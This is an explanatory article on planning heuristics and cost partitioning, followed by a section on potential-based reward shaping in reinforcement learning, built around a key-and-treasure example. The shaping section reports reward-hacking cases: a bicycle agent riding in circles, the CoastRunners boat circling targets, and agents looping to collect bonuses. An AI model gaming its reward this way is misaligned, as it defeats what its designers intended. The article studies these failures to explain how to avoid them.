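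Planning programs are prone to this mistake because they often estimate the cost of each goal separately. *Automated planning* is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that achieves given goals. Examples include space missions, transporting goods and scheduling lifts (Seipp, 2018, *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement and Saturated Cost Partitioning for Optimal Classical Planning*). A state here is a list of the facts that hold. Each action has a cost, some preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), and lists of the facts it makes true and false. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs.

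There are usually too many states to search them all, so the program uses a *heuristic*, a formula that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goals from any state. This is a value function with costs in place of rewards, so lower is better.

Suppose you want to open two locked cupboards, A and B. Fetching the key takes 5 units of effort, and opening each cupboard with it takes 1. The plan that takes the least effort uses 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 units.

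### Adding up the goals

The *additive heuristic* gives every fact its own estimate. A fact that already holds costs 0. For any other fact, the program looks at each action that would make it true, and takes the cheapest:

cost of a fact = the smallest value, over those actions, of (cost of the action + sum of the costs of its preconditions)

The estimate for the whole problem is the sum of the estimates for the goals. The estimate for holding the key is 5, so the estimate for opening A is 1 + 5 = 6. The estimate for opening B is also 6, so the total is 12, which counts the key's 5 twice.

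The rule looks like Bellman's equation, but Bellman's equation gives a value to a whole state. In the state where you hold the key, both cupboards are one step away, and the cost of getting to that state counts once. The additive heuristic splits the state into separate facts and doesn't account for what they share. Keyder and Geffner, in *Heuristics for Planning with Action Costs Revisited*, trace the heuristic to the planner HSP and to work by Bonet and Geffner (2001), and say its assumption that subgoals are independent is normally false. If we ignore the facts that actions make false, the estimate is still exact for problems with one goal and at most one precondition per action.

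The *maximum heuristic* replaces both sums with the largest single term. It gives 6 for the cupboards, which covers the key and one cupboard but leaves out the other. With ten cupboards, the optimal plan costs 15, but the additive heuristic gives 60 and the maximum heuristic still gives 6.

*New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*, by Haslum, Bonet and Geffner, shows how badly the maximum heuristic can undercount. Stacking twenty blocks that are lying on a table into a tower takes 19 moves, one for each block except the bottom one, but the heuristic gives 1 because it counts only the costliest single goal. A refinement uses the costliest pair of goals instead. That gives the correct 7 for two cupboards, but it also gives 7 for ten. Larger groups give better estimates, but the computation grows exponentially with group size.

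### Listing each action once

Another approach is to list actual actions and add up their costs. The program first simplifies the problem by ignoring the facts that actions make false, so nothing it achieves is undone. To build a plan for this simplified problem, called a *relaxed plan*, the program works backwards from the goals, choosing the lowest-cost action for each fact it needs. It puts these actions in a set, so each action is counted only once. For the cupboards, the set is {fetch key, open A, open B}, which has a total cost of 7.

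The planner FF made this *relaxed-plan heuristic* popular, but FF counted actions and ignored their costs. In *Heuristics for planning with action costs*, Keyder and Geffner proposed the *set-additive heuristic*, which takes costs into account and passes sets of actions, rather than numbers, from fact to fact. The set for holding the key is {fetch key}, and the set for opening A is {fetch key, open A}. The program takes the union of the sets for A and B, so fetching the key appears once and the total is 7. Keyder and Geffner point out that the ordinary additive heuristic does the same with lists that allow repeats. Its list for the cupboards is "fetch key, fetch key, open A, open B", which costs 12.

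Removing repeats at every stage can change which actions the program chooses. Suppose you want dinner, and the pasta is in cupboard A and the sauce in cupboard B. Cooking costs 1 and needs both cupboards open, while a takeaway costs 10. The additive heuristic estimates the cost of cooking at 1 + 12 = 13, so the program chooses the takeaway. Deleting duplicates from the relaxed plan afterwards doesn't help, because that plan contains only the takeaway. The set-additive heuristic estimates the cost of cooking at 1 + 7 = 8, so the program chooses to cook.

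Listing an action once is only correct if doing it once is enough. If the key snaps in the lock each time, you have to fetch a new one for the second cupboard, and the true cost is 12. The additive heuristic is then right by luck, and the relaxed plan's 7 is too low. Travel often causes this problem, because a relaxed plan leaves out the cost of walking back. Keyder and Geffner also tested a heuristic that estimates the cost of a route through all the places the agent must visit. In a version of a rock-collecting problem where the agent may leave some samples behind, a planner using this heuristic found plans with much lower costs than any other planner they tested.

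Keyder and Geffner tested the set-additive heuristic on 122 problems in six domains, including satellite scheduling and deliveries by lorry. With one standard search method, the additive heuristic solved 62 problems, the set-additive heuristic 57 and FF's heuristic 49. The additive heuristic double counts, but Keyder and Geffner attribute its lead to the fact that it takes less computation than the set-additive one. A search only has to rank states by how promising they look, and inflated estimates can still rank them well.

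With FF's own search method, the set-additive heuristic solved 116 of the 122 and FF's heuristic solved 117. Keyder and Geffner couldn't run the additive heuristic with this method because it needs a relaxed plan. The set-additive heuristic often took longer than FF's, but it found better plans in several domains where costs differed between actions. Their later paper suggests a compromise, which is to choose actions with the ordinary additive heuristic and remove the duplicates only at the end. The resulting plans are normally as good, and the program finds them faster. (It would still order the takeaway.)

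### When each cupboard has another way in

Now suppose you can also force the cupboards open without the key, at a cost of 4 per cupboard. The key plan still costs 7 and forcing both costs 8, so fetching the key is better. But a program that plans for each cupboard separately compares 4 with 5 + 1 = 6 each time, so it forces both.

| | Key only | Key or force |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 7 | 7 |
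| Additive | 12 | 8 |
| Maximum | 6 | 4 |
| Relaxed plan | 7 | 8 |
| Set-additive | 7 | 8 |

The additive estimate is now more accurate, but it comes from the wrong plan. Using sets doesn't help, because the key isn't in the plan, so there is no repeat to remove. The double counting happened earlier, when the program counted the key's full cost of 5 for A and again for B before comparing it with force. Anything useful for many goals is at a disadvantage in this kind of comparison, because its full cost is counted for each goal separately.

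Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Trees of Shortest Paths vs. Steiner Trees*, describe these heuristics as greedy because they never take a longer path to one goal, even when doing so would reduce the total length for all the goals. In their map example, a direct road from the start to each of two targets has length 5. A road to a junction has length 4, and a road from there to each target has length 2. The direct road is the shortest route to either target, so choosing each route separately gives a total length of 10. Connecting both targets through the junction gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Mathematicians call the shortest network that connects a given set of places a Steiner tree, and finding one is computationally intractable in general.

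The greedy choice can also fail to show a program which way to go. Suppose you need to buy bread and post a letter. There is a bakery two doors to your left, a post office four doors to your right and another bakery five doors to your right. The shortest route is to walk right, which completes both errands in five steps. If the program estimates each errand separately, using the nearest bakery, it gets 2 + 4 = 6. The estimate is still 6 after one step left (1 + 5) or one step right (3 + 3), so neither direction looks like progress. Keyder and Geffner give an example of this form.

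Their remedy is to repair the relaxed plan one piece at a time. The program picks a fact, removes the actions that serve only that fact, and checks whether the rest of the plan allows a lower-cost way to achieve it. Suppose there is a third cupboard, C, that only the key can open. The relaxed plan is to fetch the key, open C, and force A and B, which costs 5 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 14. When the program removes "force A", the plan still includes fetching the key, so opening A with it adds only 1. The same is true of B, so the repaired plan costs 8, the lowest possible.

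But this repair can't solve the two-cupboard problem. If the program removes "force A", the rest of the plan contains only "force B", and getting the key just for A would cost 6. The same is true if it removes "force B" instead. The program would have to replace both actions at once, but the method tries one piece at a time.

Keyder and Geffner tested the repair in ten domains and found a large effect in three. In one, which involves controlling a complex printer, the number of problems solved rose from 16 to 24 out of 30. Elsewhere the extra computation slightly reduced the number solved. Better estimates didn't always lead to better plans. The repair reduced the cost of relaxed plans most in a peg puzzle, but the final plans there were about as good as before.

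### Estimates that are never too high

When a user wants the lowest-cost plan, any overestimate can make the planner miss it. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost in any state. The maximum heuristic is admissible because every plan has to achieve the highest-cost goal. The additive heuristic isn't, since it gives 12 for a problem whose true cost is 7. A relaxed plan built goal by goal isn't admissible either, since it can give 8 for the same problem.

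A* is a standard search method. For each state it has reached, it adds the cost so far to the estimated remaining cost, and it always continues from the state with the lowest total. It stops when that state satisfies all the goals.

Suppose fetching the key takes two steps, walking to the hall for 3 and picking up the key for 2. If A* uses the additive heuristic, it compares these first moves:

- Force A: 4 so far, plus 4 for forcing B, for a total of 8.
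- Walk to the hall: 3 so far, plus 2 + 1 = 3 for each cupboard, for a total of 9.

A* therefore returns the plan that forces A and then B, which costs 8. The true remaining cost from the hall is only 4, for a total of 7, but the heuristic counted picking up the key twice. If fetching the key were a single step, A* would have found the plan that costs 7, because after that step the key is in your hand and the remaining estimate is 2, for a total of 5 + 2 = 7. FF's search might miss that plan even then, because it considers only actions that achieve something the relaxed plan needs, and a plan to force both cupboards doesn't need a key.

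With an admissible heuristic, A* can't stop before it finds the lowest-cost plan. Until then, there is always some state along that plan that A* has reached but not yet continued from. The total for that state can't exceed the plan's cost, so A* will continue from there before it accepts a plan with a higher cost. With the maximum heuristic, for instance, walking to the hall has a total of 3 + 3 = 6, and A* goes there first.

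The cost of the lowest-cost relaxed plan, here 7, would be an admissible estimate. But *Implicit Abstraction Heuristics* (Katz and Domshlak, 2010) notes that finding such a plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time.

Haslum and colleagues found a way to add estimates without overcounting that takes less computation. They divide the actions into groups that don't overlap, compute the maximum heuristic once for each group while treating all actions outside it as free, and add the results. Suppose the first group for the cupboards contains "fetch key" and "open A", and the second contains "open B". If force isn't an option, the first estimate is 6 and the second is 1, since the key is free there. The total is 7, which is exact. For the tower of blocks, giving each block its own group also gives the exact answer.

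This works less well when force is an option. If one group contains the key and everything that opens A, and the other contains everything that opens B, the first estimate is 4, for forcing A, and the second is 1, for opening B with a key that counts as zero. The total is 5, and no other grouping gives a higher one. This estimate is admissible but well below 7.

### Splitting the cost of the key

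The groups assign each action's whole cost to one estimate. *Cost partitioning* can split that cost between estimates. Katz and Domshlak (2008), in *Optimal Additive Composition of Abstraction-based Admissible Heuristics*, use the rule that an action's shares may not add up to more than its real cost. Suppose one heuristic deals only with cupboard A and another only with B, and each counts half of the key's cost. Opening A with the key then costs 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, which is less than forcing it. B also costs 3.5, so the total is 7, the real cost of opening both with the key.

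| Key cost charged to A | Key cost charged to B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

The first row is the additive heuristic again, and it breaks the rule because its shares add up to 10. All the other rows are admissible. For any plan that works, A's estimate can't exceed the total of A's shares across the plan's actions, and the same holds for B. Since the shares of each action add up to no more than its cost, the two totals together can't exceed the cost of the plan. The sum of the two estimates therefore can't exceed the cost of any working plan, including the one with the lowest cost.

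Katz and Domshlak showed that a computer can find the best split by linear programming. Let x and y be the shares of the key's cost, and a and b the estimates for the two cupboards. The program has to make a + b as large as possible, subject to

- a ≤ x + 1 and a ≤ 4
- b ≤ y + 1 and b ≤ 4
- x + y ≤ 5

Adding the constraints a ≤ x + 1 and b ≤ y + 1 gives a + b ≤ 7, so no split can do better. More than one split may be best (3 and 2 works as well as 2.5 each), as when one benefit is divided among several resources, but the planner only needs the total. The best split is always at least as good as the maximum of several heuristics, since assigning all costs to the heuristic with the highest estimate already gives that maximum.

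Even the best split of action costs between heuristics can underestimate the true cost. Suppose there are three cupboards and three keys, each key opens a different pair of cupboards, and fetching a key costs 2. Opening a cupboard is free. Opening all three requires two keys, so the true cost is 4. But if each heuristic considers one cupboard, the best split assigns a cost of 1 to each of the two cupboards that a key opens, and the total is 3. This is the cost of fetching half of each key, which no actual plan can do.

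The best split also depends on the state. If A is already open and you don't have the key, the lowest-cost way to finish is to force B for 4. The even split gives only 3.5, because it assigns half of the key's cost to A, which no longer needs opening. Assigning the key's whole cost to B gives the correct 4. To get the best estimate everywhere, the planner has to solve a new linear programme at every state it examines. Katz and Domshlak expected sceptics to object to this, and answered that the time saved by examining fewer states would eventually exceed the time spent computing better estimates.

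### Accuracy and computing time

So far, faster and rougher methods have mostly done better. *Saturated Cost Partitioning for Optimal Classical Planning* (Seipp, Keller and Helmert, 2020) describes *saturated cost partitioning*, which handles the heuristics one at a time. It gives each heuristic all the remaining costs, works out how much of each cost the heuristic needs to keep its estimates unchanged, and passes the rest to the next heuristic.

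The saturated method can start with cupboard A. With the key's full cost of 5, the estimate for A is 4 without the key and 1 with it. Fetching the key lowers the estimate by 3, so a key cost of 3 is enough to preserve both estimates. The remaining 2 goes to B, whose estimate is then 2 + 1 = 3. The total is 4 + 3 = 7. A greedy all-or-nothing method would assign all 5 to A, for a total estimate of only 5. In *A Comparison of Cost Partitioning Algorithms for Optimal Classical Planning*, Seipp, Keller and Helmert (2017) proved that the saturated method dominates the greedy one.

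The order of the heuristics can affect the estimate. If cupboard A is already open and you don't have the key, starting with A still reserves 3 of the key's cost for A and leaves B with an estimate of 3. Starting with B gives the correct 4. If B is the open cupboard instead, starting with A is better. Seipp and colleagues therefore compute the estimate for several orders and take the largest, which is still admissible. They can't try every order in a large problem, because even ten heuristics have more than 3.6 million possible orders. In *Graph-based Orders for Saturated Cost Partitioning*, Höft tries to represent the orders more compactly by using cases where the order of two heuristics makes no difference.

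Seipp compared the main methods on 1,667 tasks from international planning competitions, with a 30-minute limit per task. Saturated cost partitioning performed best with every kind of heuristic he tried.

In *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on examples of optimal splits, so that the planner could use predicted splits instead of solving a linear programme at every state. For each action, the predicted fractions always add up to 1, so a bad prediction can make the estimate too low but never too high. The researchers believe this is the first machine-learned heuristic guaranteed to be admissible.

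They tested it on 348 tasks in six domains, again with a limit of 30 minutes. The largest domain involves moving passengers by lift.

| Method | Tasks solved (of 348) | Lift tasks solved (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 285 | 146 |
| Greedy all-or-nothing | 198 | 70 |
| Optimal split | 157 | 50 |
| Learned split (four versions) | 133–137 | 40–42 |

The method with the best estimates solved little more than half as many tasks as the saturated method. The lift tasks exaggerate the difference between the saturated and greedy methods, since they account for 76 of the 87 extra tasks that the saturated method solved. In a domain about transporting packages, the optimal split solved the most tasks, 33 of 63, compared with 26 for the saturated method. So a slow, accurate heuristic can be worth using, but only if it reduces the number of states by a larger factor than it increases the time spent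 on each. If it takes a hundred times as long per state, it has to search less than a hundredth as many states.

For most tasks that both methods solved, the search examined fewer states with the learned splits than with the greedy method. But each state took too long to evaluate, even though the learned method had a powerful graphics processor and the others ran on a single processor core. Predicting the split took only 3.42% of the evaluation time on average. Describing each state to the network and computing the separate heuristics took up most of the rest. Barral and colleagues hope to speed up that work by moving it to the graphics processor as well. They also suggest using the same split for many states instead of predicting a new one each time.

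## Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The planning programs that opened the cupboards started with a description of every action. A reinforcement learning agent often has no such description and learns what its actions do by trying them. If the treasure is the only reward, the agent gets no reward to learn from until it happens to pick up the key, open the door and reach the treasure in a single attempt.

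An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal can take a very long time to learn how. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After 3,000 training episodes on an 8-by-8 grid with a reward only at the goal, the agents succeeded in 2.3% of attempts.

Reaching the goal once doesn't solve the problem either. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) plots what a simple learner gains from a single episode in a building with four rooms. The learner raises its estimate only for the last move before the goal. Later successes can spread the value back one move at a time, as the rounds of value iteration did.

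Designers therefore often add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant only to guide learning. For example, they might reward the agent for picking up the key. This adds the key's instrumental value to a reward function that already includes the treasure's full value of 10.

### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learning program to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward again on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

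Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back therefore earn a total of 3 − 2 = 1. The example has no discounting, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

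OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the agent's reward was its score, which it could raise by hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. A Manhattan Institute article quotes OpenAI's account that the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored more than it could have by completing the course. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy.

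Each program had learned a way to earn more reward than it would have by doing what its designers wanted.

### A bonus for the key

The same thing can happen in the treasure example. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 3 each time the agent picks up the key, and the agent can also drop it. It picks up the key at step 1, drops it at step 2, picks it up again at step 3, and so on for ever. This is worth

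3 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 2.7 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 14.2

Fetching the treasure is worth 2.7 for the key plus the original 7.29, for a total of 9.99. An agent that maximizes this reward will never open the door.

A smaller bonus would avoid the loop, which is better than the treasure only if the bonus exceeds 10 × (1 − γ²), or 1.9 here. But this limit depends on how patient the agent is. With γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.2, because the agent values later pickups almost as much as the first.

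The designer could instead give the bonus only once per episode. The loop is then worth just 2.7, so the agent goes on to the treasure. But suppose the room also has a window through which the agent can reach the treasure at step 2 without the key. That route is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, while the key route is worth 7.29 without the bonus. The bonus raises the key route to 9.99, so the agent takes the slower route because it earns reward for getting closer to the treasure and again for reaching it.

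Rewarding the agent at every step for how promising its current state is would be worse. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 3 for each step the agent holds the key in the first room and 6 for each step in the open doorway. Going straight to the treasure gives a return of 2.7 + 4.86 + 7.29 = 14.85, while standing in the doorway for ever gives 2.7 + 48.6 = 51.3. If the reward were each state's value V instead, the agent's return would be exactly the faulty sum that made an earlier agent postpone the treasure for ever. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naive shaping rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants and can make a robot's performance erratic without careful tuning.

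### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids these problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, to indicate how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the true reward,

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that every policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse.

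The proof depends on *telescoping*, the cancelling of intermediate terms when successive differences are added up. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping reward for the first move is γ · Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The reward for the second move comes one step later, so it is worth γ² · Φ(s₂) − γ · Φ(s₁). When we add the two, γ · Φ(s₁) cancels. Each further move cancels the leftover from the one before, and after n moves the total is

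γⁿ · Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero, as long as γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. Episodes that end need an extra condition. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state. Every course of events from that state therefore loses the same amount, and so does the average when chance is involved, so the policies stay in the same order.

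Klassen proves the theorem from the Bellman equation instead. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the original task's equation gives the shaped task's equation, with values of V(s) − Φ(s). He adds that the same relation holds for any policy. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best in the original task therefore falls 0.1 short in the shaped task too.

In the treasure example, let the potentials be 0 at the start, 3 with the key, 6 at the open door and 0 at the treasure. Picking up the key earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, almost as much as the bonus did. Dropping it one step later earns −3, which is −2.7 after discounting, so the loop earns nothing overall. An agent that goes on to the treasure earns 2.7, then 2.4, and then loses 6. After discounting, the total is 2.7 + 2.16 − 4.86 = 0, so the final loss cancels the earlier rewards.

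| Plan | True value | 3 for every pickup | 3 for the first pickup | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and drop the key for ever | 0 | 14.21 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Fetch the treasure with the key | 7.29 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 7.29 |
| Fetch the treasure through the window | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |

The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the idea without discounting, in which case the shaping rewards only need to add up to zero around any loop. But if the agent discounts and the shaping reward is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), picking up the key adds 3 and dropping it subtracts 2.7, so the agent gains 0.3 from each loop. On the way to the treasure, it gains 3 + 2.7 − 4.86 = 0.84. This raises the value of the key route to 8.13, just above the 8.1 for the window, so the agent again takes the slower route.

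### The converse, and the end of an episode

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward isn't a change in potential, there is some task in which adding it can lead the agent to a worse policy. The converse therefore applies when the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to states or what the true reward is. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the original proof makes an assumption about the transition probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result from weaker assumptions in 2022.

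Other changes can be harmless in a particular task. For example, a one-time bonus of 0.5 for the key would be safe because it raises the value of the key route to only 7.74, below the window's 8.1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a designer can't tell that 0.5 is safe and 1 is not without knowing the values of the two routes, which the agent is supposed to find out.

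When an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿ · Φ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose an empty room next to the treasure is also three steps from the start and also ends the episode. If the designer gives it a potential of 12, an agent that goes there keeps 0.729 × 12 = 8.75, which is more than the 7.29 it would get with the key and the treasure. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) cites *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) for the remedy of setting the potential of every end state to zero. The last move into the empty room then cancels everything the agent gained on the way there.

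The condition matters even if every episode ends in the same place. Suppose the treasure has a potential of −20. Arriving at step k then adds (10 − 20) × 0.9ᵏ to the agent's total. This is always negative but gets closer to zero the longer the agent waits, so the agent does best by never arriving. If an episode can also end because time runs out, the state in which that happens counts as an end state too. Otherwise the agent could gain from being in a state with high potential at that moment.

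### A first guess that experience corrects

Potentials also have a simpler interpretation. Many learning programs keep a table of *Q-values*. Each one is an estimate of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the program compares its old estimate with

reward + γ · (highest Q-value in the next state)

and moves the estimate part of the way towards that figure.

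Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners, one that gets shaping rewards and one that gets none but whose table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. He proved that if both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections at every step.

In the treasure example, suppose the shaped learner's table starts with zeros and the other learner's table starts with the potentials. When the shaped learner picks up the key, it receives 2.7 and its estimate was 0, so its error is 2.7. The other learner receives nothing, but it reaches a state where its table lists 3 for every action, so its error is 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. When each opens the door, the shaped learner receives 2.4 and its estimate was again 0, so its error is 2.4. The other learner's estimate was 3 and it reaches a state its table lists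 as 6, so its error is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. If both correct by half the error, their estimates for opening the door become 1.2 and 4.2, which still differ by 3, the potential of holding the key.

The difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. The two learners behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on how far apart the Q-values are, and Wiewiora says nearly all the usual rules are of this kind.

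A potential is a first guess about the value of a state, which the agent gradually replaces as it learns from experience. But learning never removes the effect of the bonus for the key, because the agent keeps receiving it. Wiewiora recommends that designers who store values in a table use the potentials as the initial values instead of shaping. Shaping may still be useful when there are too many states to list.

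### The advantage function

If a potential is a guess at the value of a state, the best potential should be the value itself. Klassen notes that with Φ = V, every state in the shaped task would have a value of zero, and learning would be easy. The agent would never need to look beyond its next reward. On average, the reward for taking action a in state s would be

A(s, a) = r(s) + γ · (expected V of the next state) − V(s)

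This is the *advantage* of the action. With the key in hand, opening the door has an advantage of 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, while dropping the key has an advantage of 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. The best action has an advantage of zero because V(s) already includes the value of everything that action leads to.

A designer who knew V would not need to train the agent, but many programs estimate V while they learn, using the value under the agent's current policy. An action then has a positive advantage if it is better than what the agent usually does in that state, and the program makes that action more likely.

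The lock that jams one time in five shows how this assigns credit. The start is worth 5.83 and holding the key is worth 6.48. Picking up the key earns no credit, since 0.9 × 6.48 is 5.83. If the lock opens, the agent gains 1.62 by moving from a state worth 6.48 to one worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the lock jams, it loses the whole 6.48. The gain and loss average out to zero, because 0.8 × 1.62 equals 0.2 × 6.48. After the lock has opened, reaching the treasure earns no further credit. Adding up the differences along any course of events gives the return minus V at the start, by the same cancelling as before, so the treasure counts only once.

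Designers usually have to use a rough estimate. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues used on a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and has a 0.8 probability of going in the intended direction; otherwise, the direction is random. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per move, so they set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8. The potential is −12.5 at ten squares from the goal.

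In another of their tasks, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five stages. If t is a guess at the number of moves for the whole trip and n is the number of stages completed, the potential is

−t · (5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5

The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is, on average, halfway through its current stage. With t = 20, the potential rises by 4 at each flag because the agent probably has four fewer moves left, not because the flag itself is worth anything.

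### When potentials don't help

Telescoping protects the goal, but it also removes much of the guidance for some learning methods. These methods wait until an episode ends, calculate the whole return, and make the episode's actions more likely if the return was high. Suppose the agent hasn't found the treasure yet. In one episode it picks up the key and then wanders until time runs out. In another it never leaves its starting place. The shaping rewards add up to zero in both, so a method that uses only totals can't learn from them that the key was worth picking up. A method that learns from each step can use the 2.7 immediately.

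The same is true from any later state. Shaping lowers every return from state s by Φ(s), whatever the agent does next, so it can't help the agent compare actions there. It may make the returns less noisy, since a good potential removes the part that depends only on the state. But many programs already subtract an estimate of the state's value for that purpose, and a perfect estimate would cancel the shaping.

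Okudo and Yamada (2021) report in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential works poorly if it is high at each subgoal and zero everywhere else. If a doorway halfway to the goal has a potential of 3 and every other place has 0, the agent earns 2.7 for reaching the doorway and loses 3 for leaving it, even if it leaves in the right direction. Okudo and Yamada made the potential depend on how many subgoals the agent had already reached, so it stayed high after the agent left a subgoal. They showed that a potential can depend on the agent's history in this way without changing the best policy. With subgoals suggested by volunteers, their method learned faster than the others they tried on two navigation tasks and a robot task.

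Lo and colleagues calculated values for a few subgoals, used them to estimate the values of nearby states, and made those estimates the potential. Their agents learned much faster in the building with four rooms. The method still worked when subgoals were somewhat off the best route, but very poor subgoals harmed performance. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about the best policy, not how long a learner takes to find it. According to Wiewiora, if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

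Müller and Kudenko got their potential from a small vision-language model, which handles both images and text. They showed it pairs of images and asked which was closer to achieving the task, then trained a second model on the answers and used its scores as the potential. This sped up learning on simulated robot tasks, even though the answers were often wrong. Other researchers have used such scores directly as the reward, in which case the agent can learn the wrong task from a wrong score. Müller and Kudenko say that when the scores serve as a potential, wrong answers only reduce the speedup. That seems too optimistic given what Lo and colleagues found with very poor subgoals, though the best policy does stay the same.

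They also keep every potential below the reward for reaching the goal. For example, if the open door has a potential of 12, the last move subtracts 12 and adds a treasure worth 9 after discounting. A new learner therefore loses 3 the first time it reaches the treasure. It would eventually correct this impression, but it might avoid the treasure for a long time first.

Changing the potential during training causes other difficulties. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent is in that state. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in a published method that relied on this result. The method turns a person's advice into a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. The leftover term then differs between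 actions, so the agent has to add it back before comparing them. The method used the potential from the beginning of training, which was zero, instead of the current one. Its inventors had tested it only with good advice, so the mistake didn't show. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected it, good advice no longer made learning faster. They proposed leaving the rewards alone and nudging the agent's choices towards the advice at first, then less and less.

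In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods with changing rewards and considers it unresolved how the speed of those changes relates to the learner's stability. One practical difficulty is that many programs store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly, so the stored shaping rewards go out of date when the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko recompute them after every update. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert exploration bonuses into potential form.

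Many designers still use plain bonuses. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write shaping rewards for their grid worlds as program code. They didn't require the code to use potentials, and they acknowledge that even a one-time bonus can change which route an agent prefers. One common fault was "reward flooding", in which the agent can accumulate shaping rewards without completing the task. The code also relied on mistaken assumptions about how the environment reported events. On a 5-by-5 version of the key task, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without shaping but 85.3% with the model's first reward. In a lava-avoidance task, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2%. Results varied a lot between runs, but shaping seems to have reduced success on tasks that agents could often solve without it.

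The researchers then ran short training trials, looked for warning signs such as high reward with little success, and asked the model to revise its code. On the 8-by-8 key task, success rose to 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for agents without shaping. The revisions' contribution is less clear, because much of the improvement also appeared when the prompt simply described the typical faults. The researchers used matched prompts to compare first attempts with revised ones on two tasks and three language models, including the newer Claude Opus 5. None of the six differences was statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

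### Rewards for agents with limits

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguish the designer's goal from the reward the agent learns from. They argue that the best reward is the one that leads a particular agent, with its own learning method and limited lifetime, to do best by the designer's goal. That reward need not be the same as the goal, so rewarding a means can be more than a harmless aid to learning.

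In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a grid with food in one place and water in another, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. The designer cares only about how much of the time the agent isn't hungry. When the researchers searched for the best reward function, they found that agents did better by this measure if the reward also took thirst into account, and so treated water partly as an end even though it was only a means to eating.

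Yudkowsky's agent that cares only about passing on its genes could do without a terminal value for eating only because it could work out what food is for. Singh and colleagues were interested in agents that can't work this out, or would take too long to do so.

The bonus of 3 for every pickup made a perfect planner loop forever, but it helps the agent that looks only two steps ahead. Without the bonus, that agent had no reason to pick up the key. With it, the agent sees a reward one step away and takes the key. The treasure is then within view and worth 8.1, while dropping the key and picking it up again is worth only 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so the agent goes on to the treasure.

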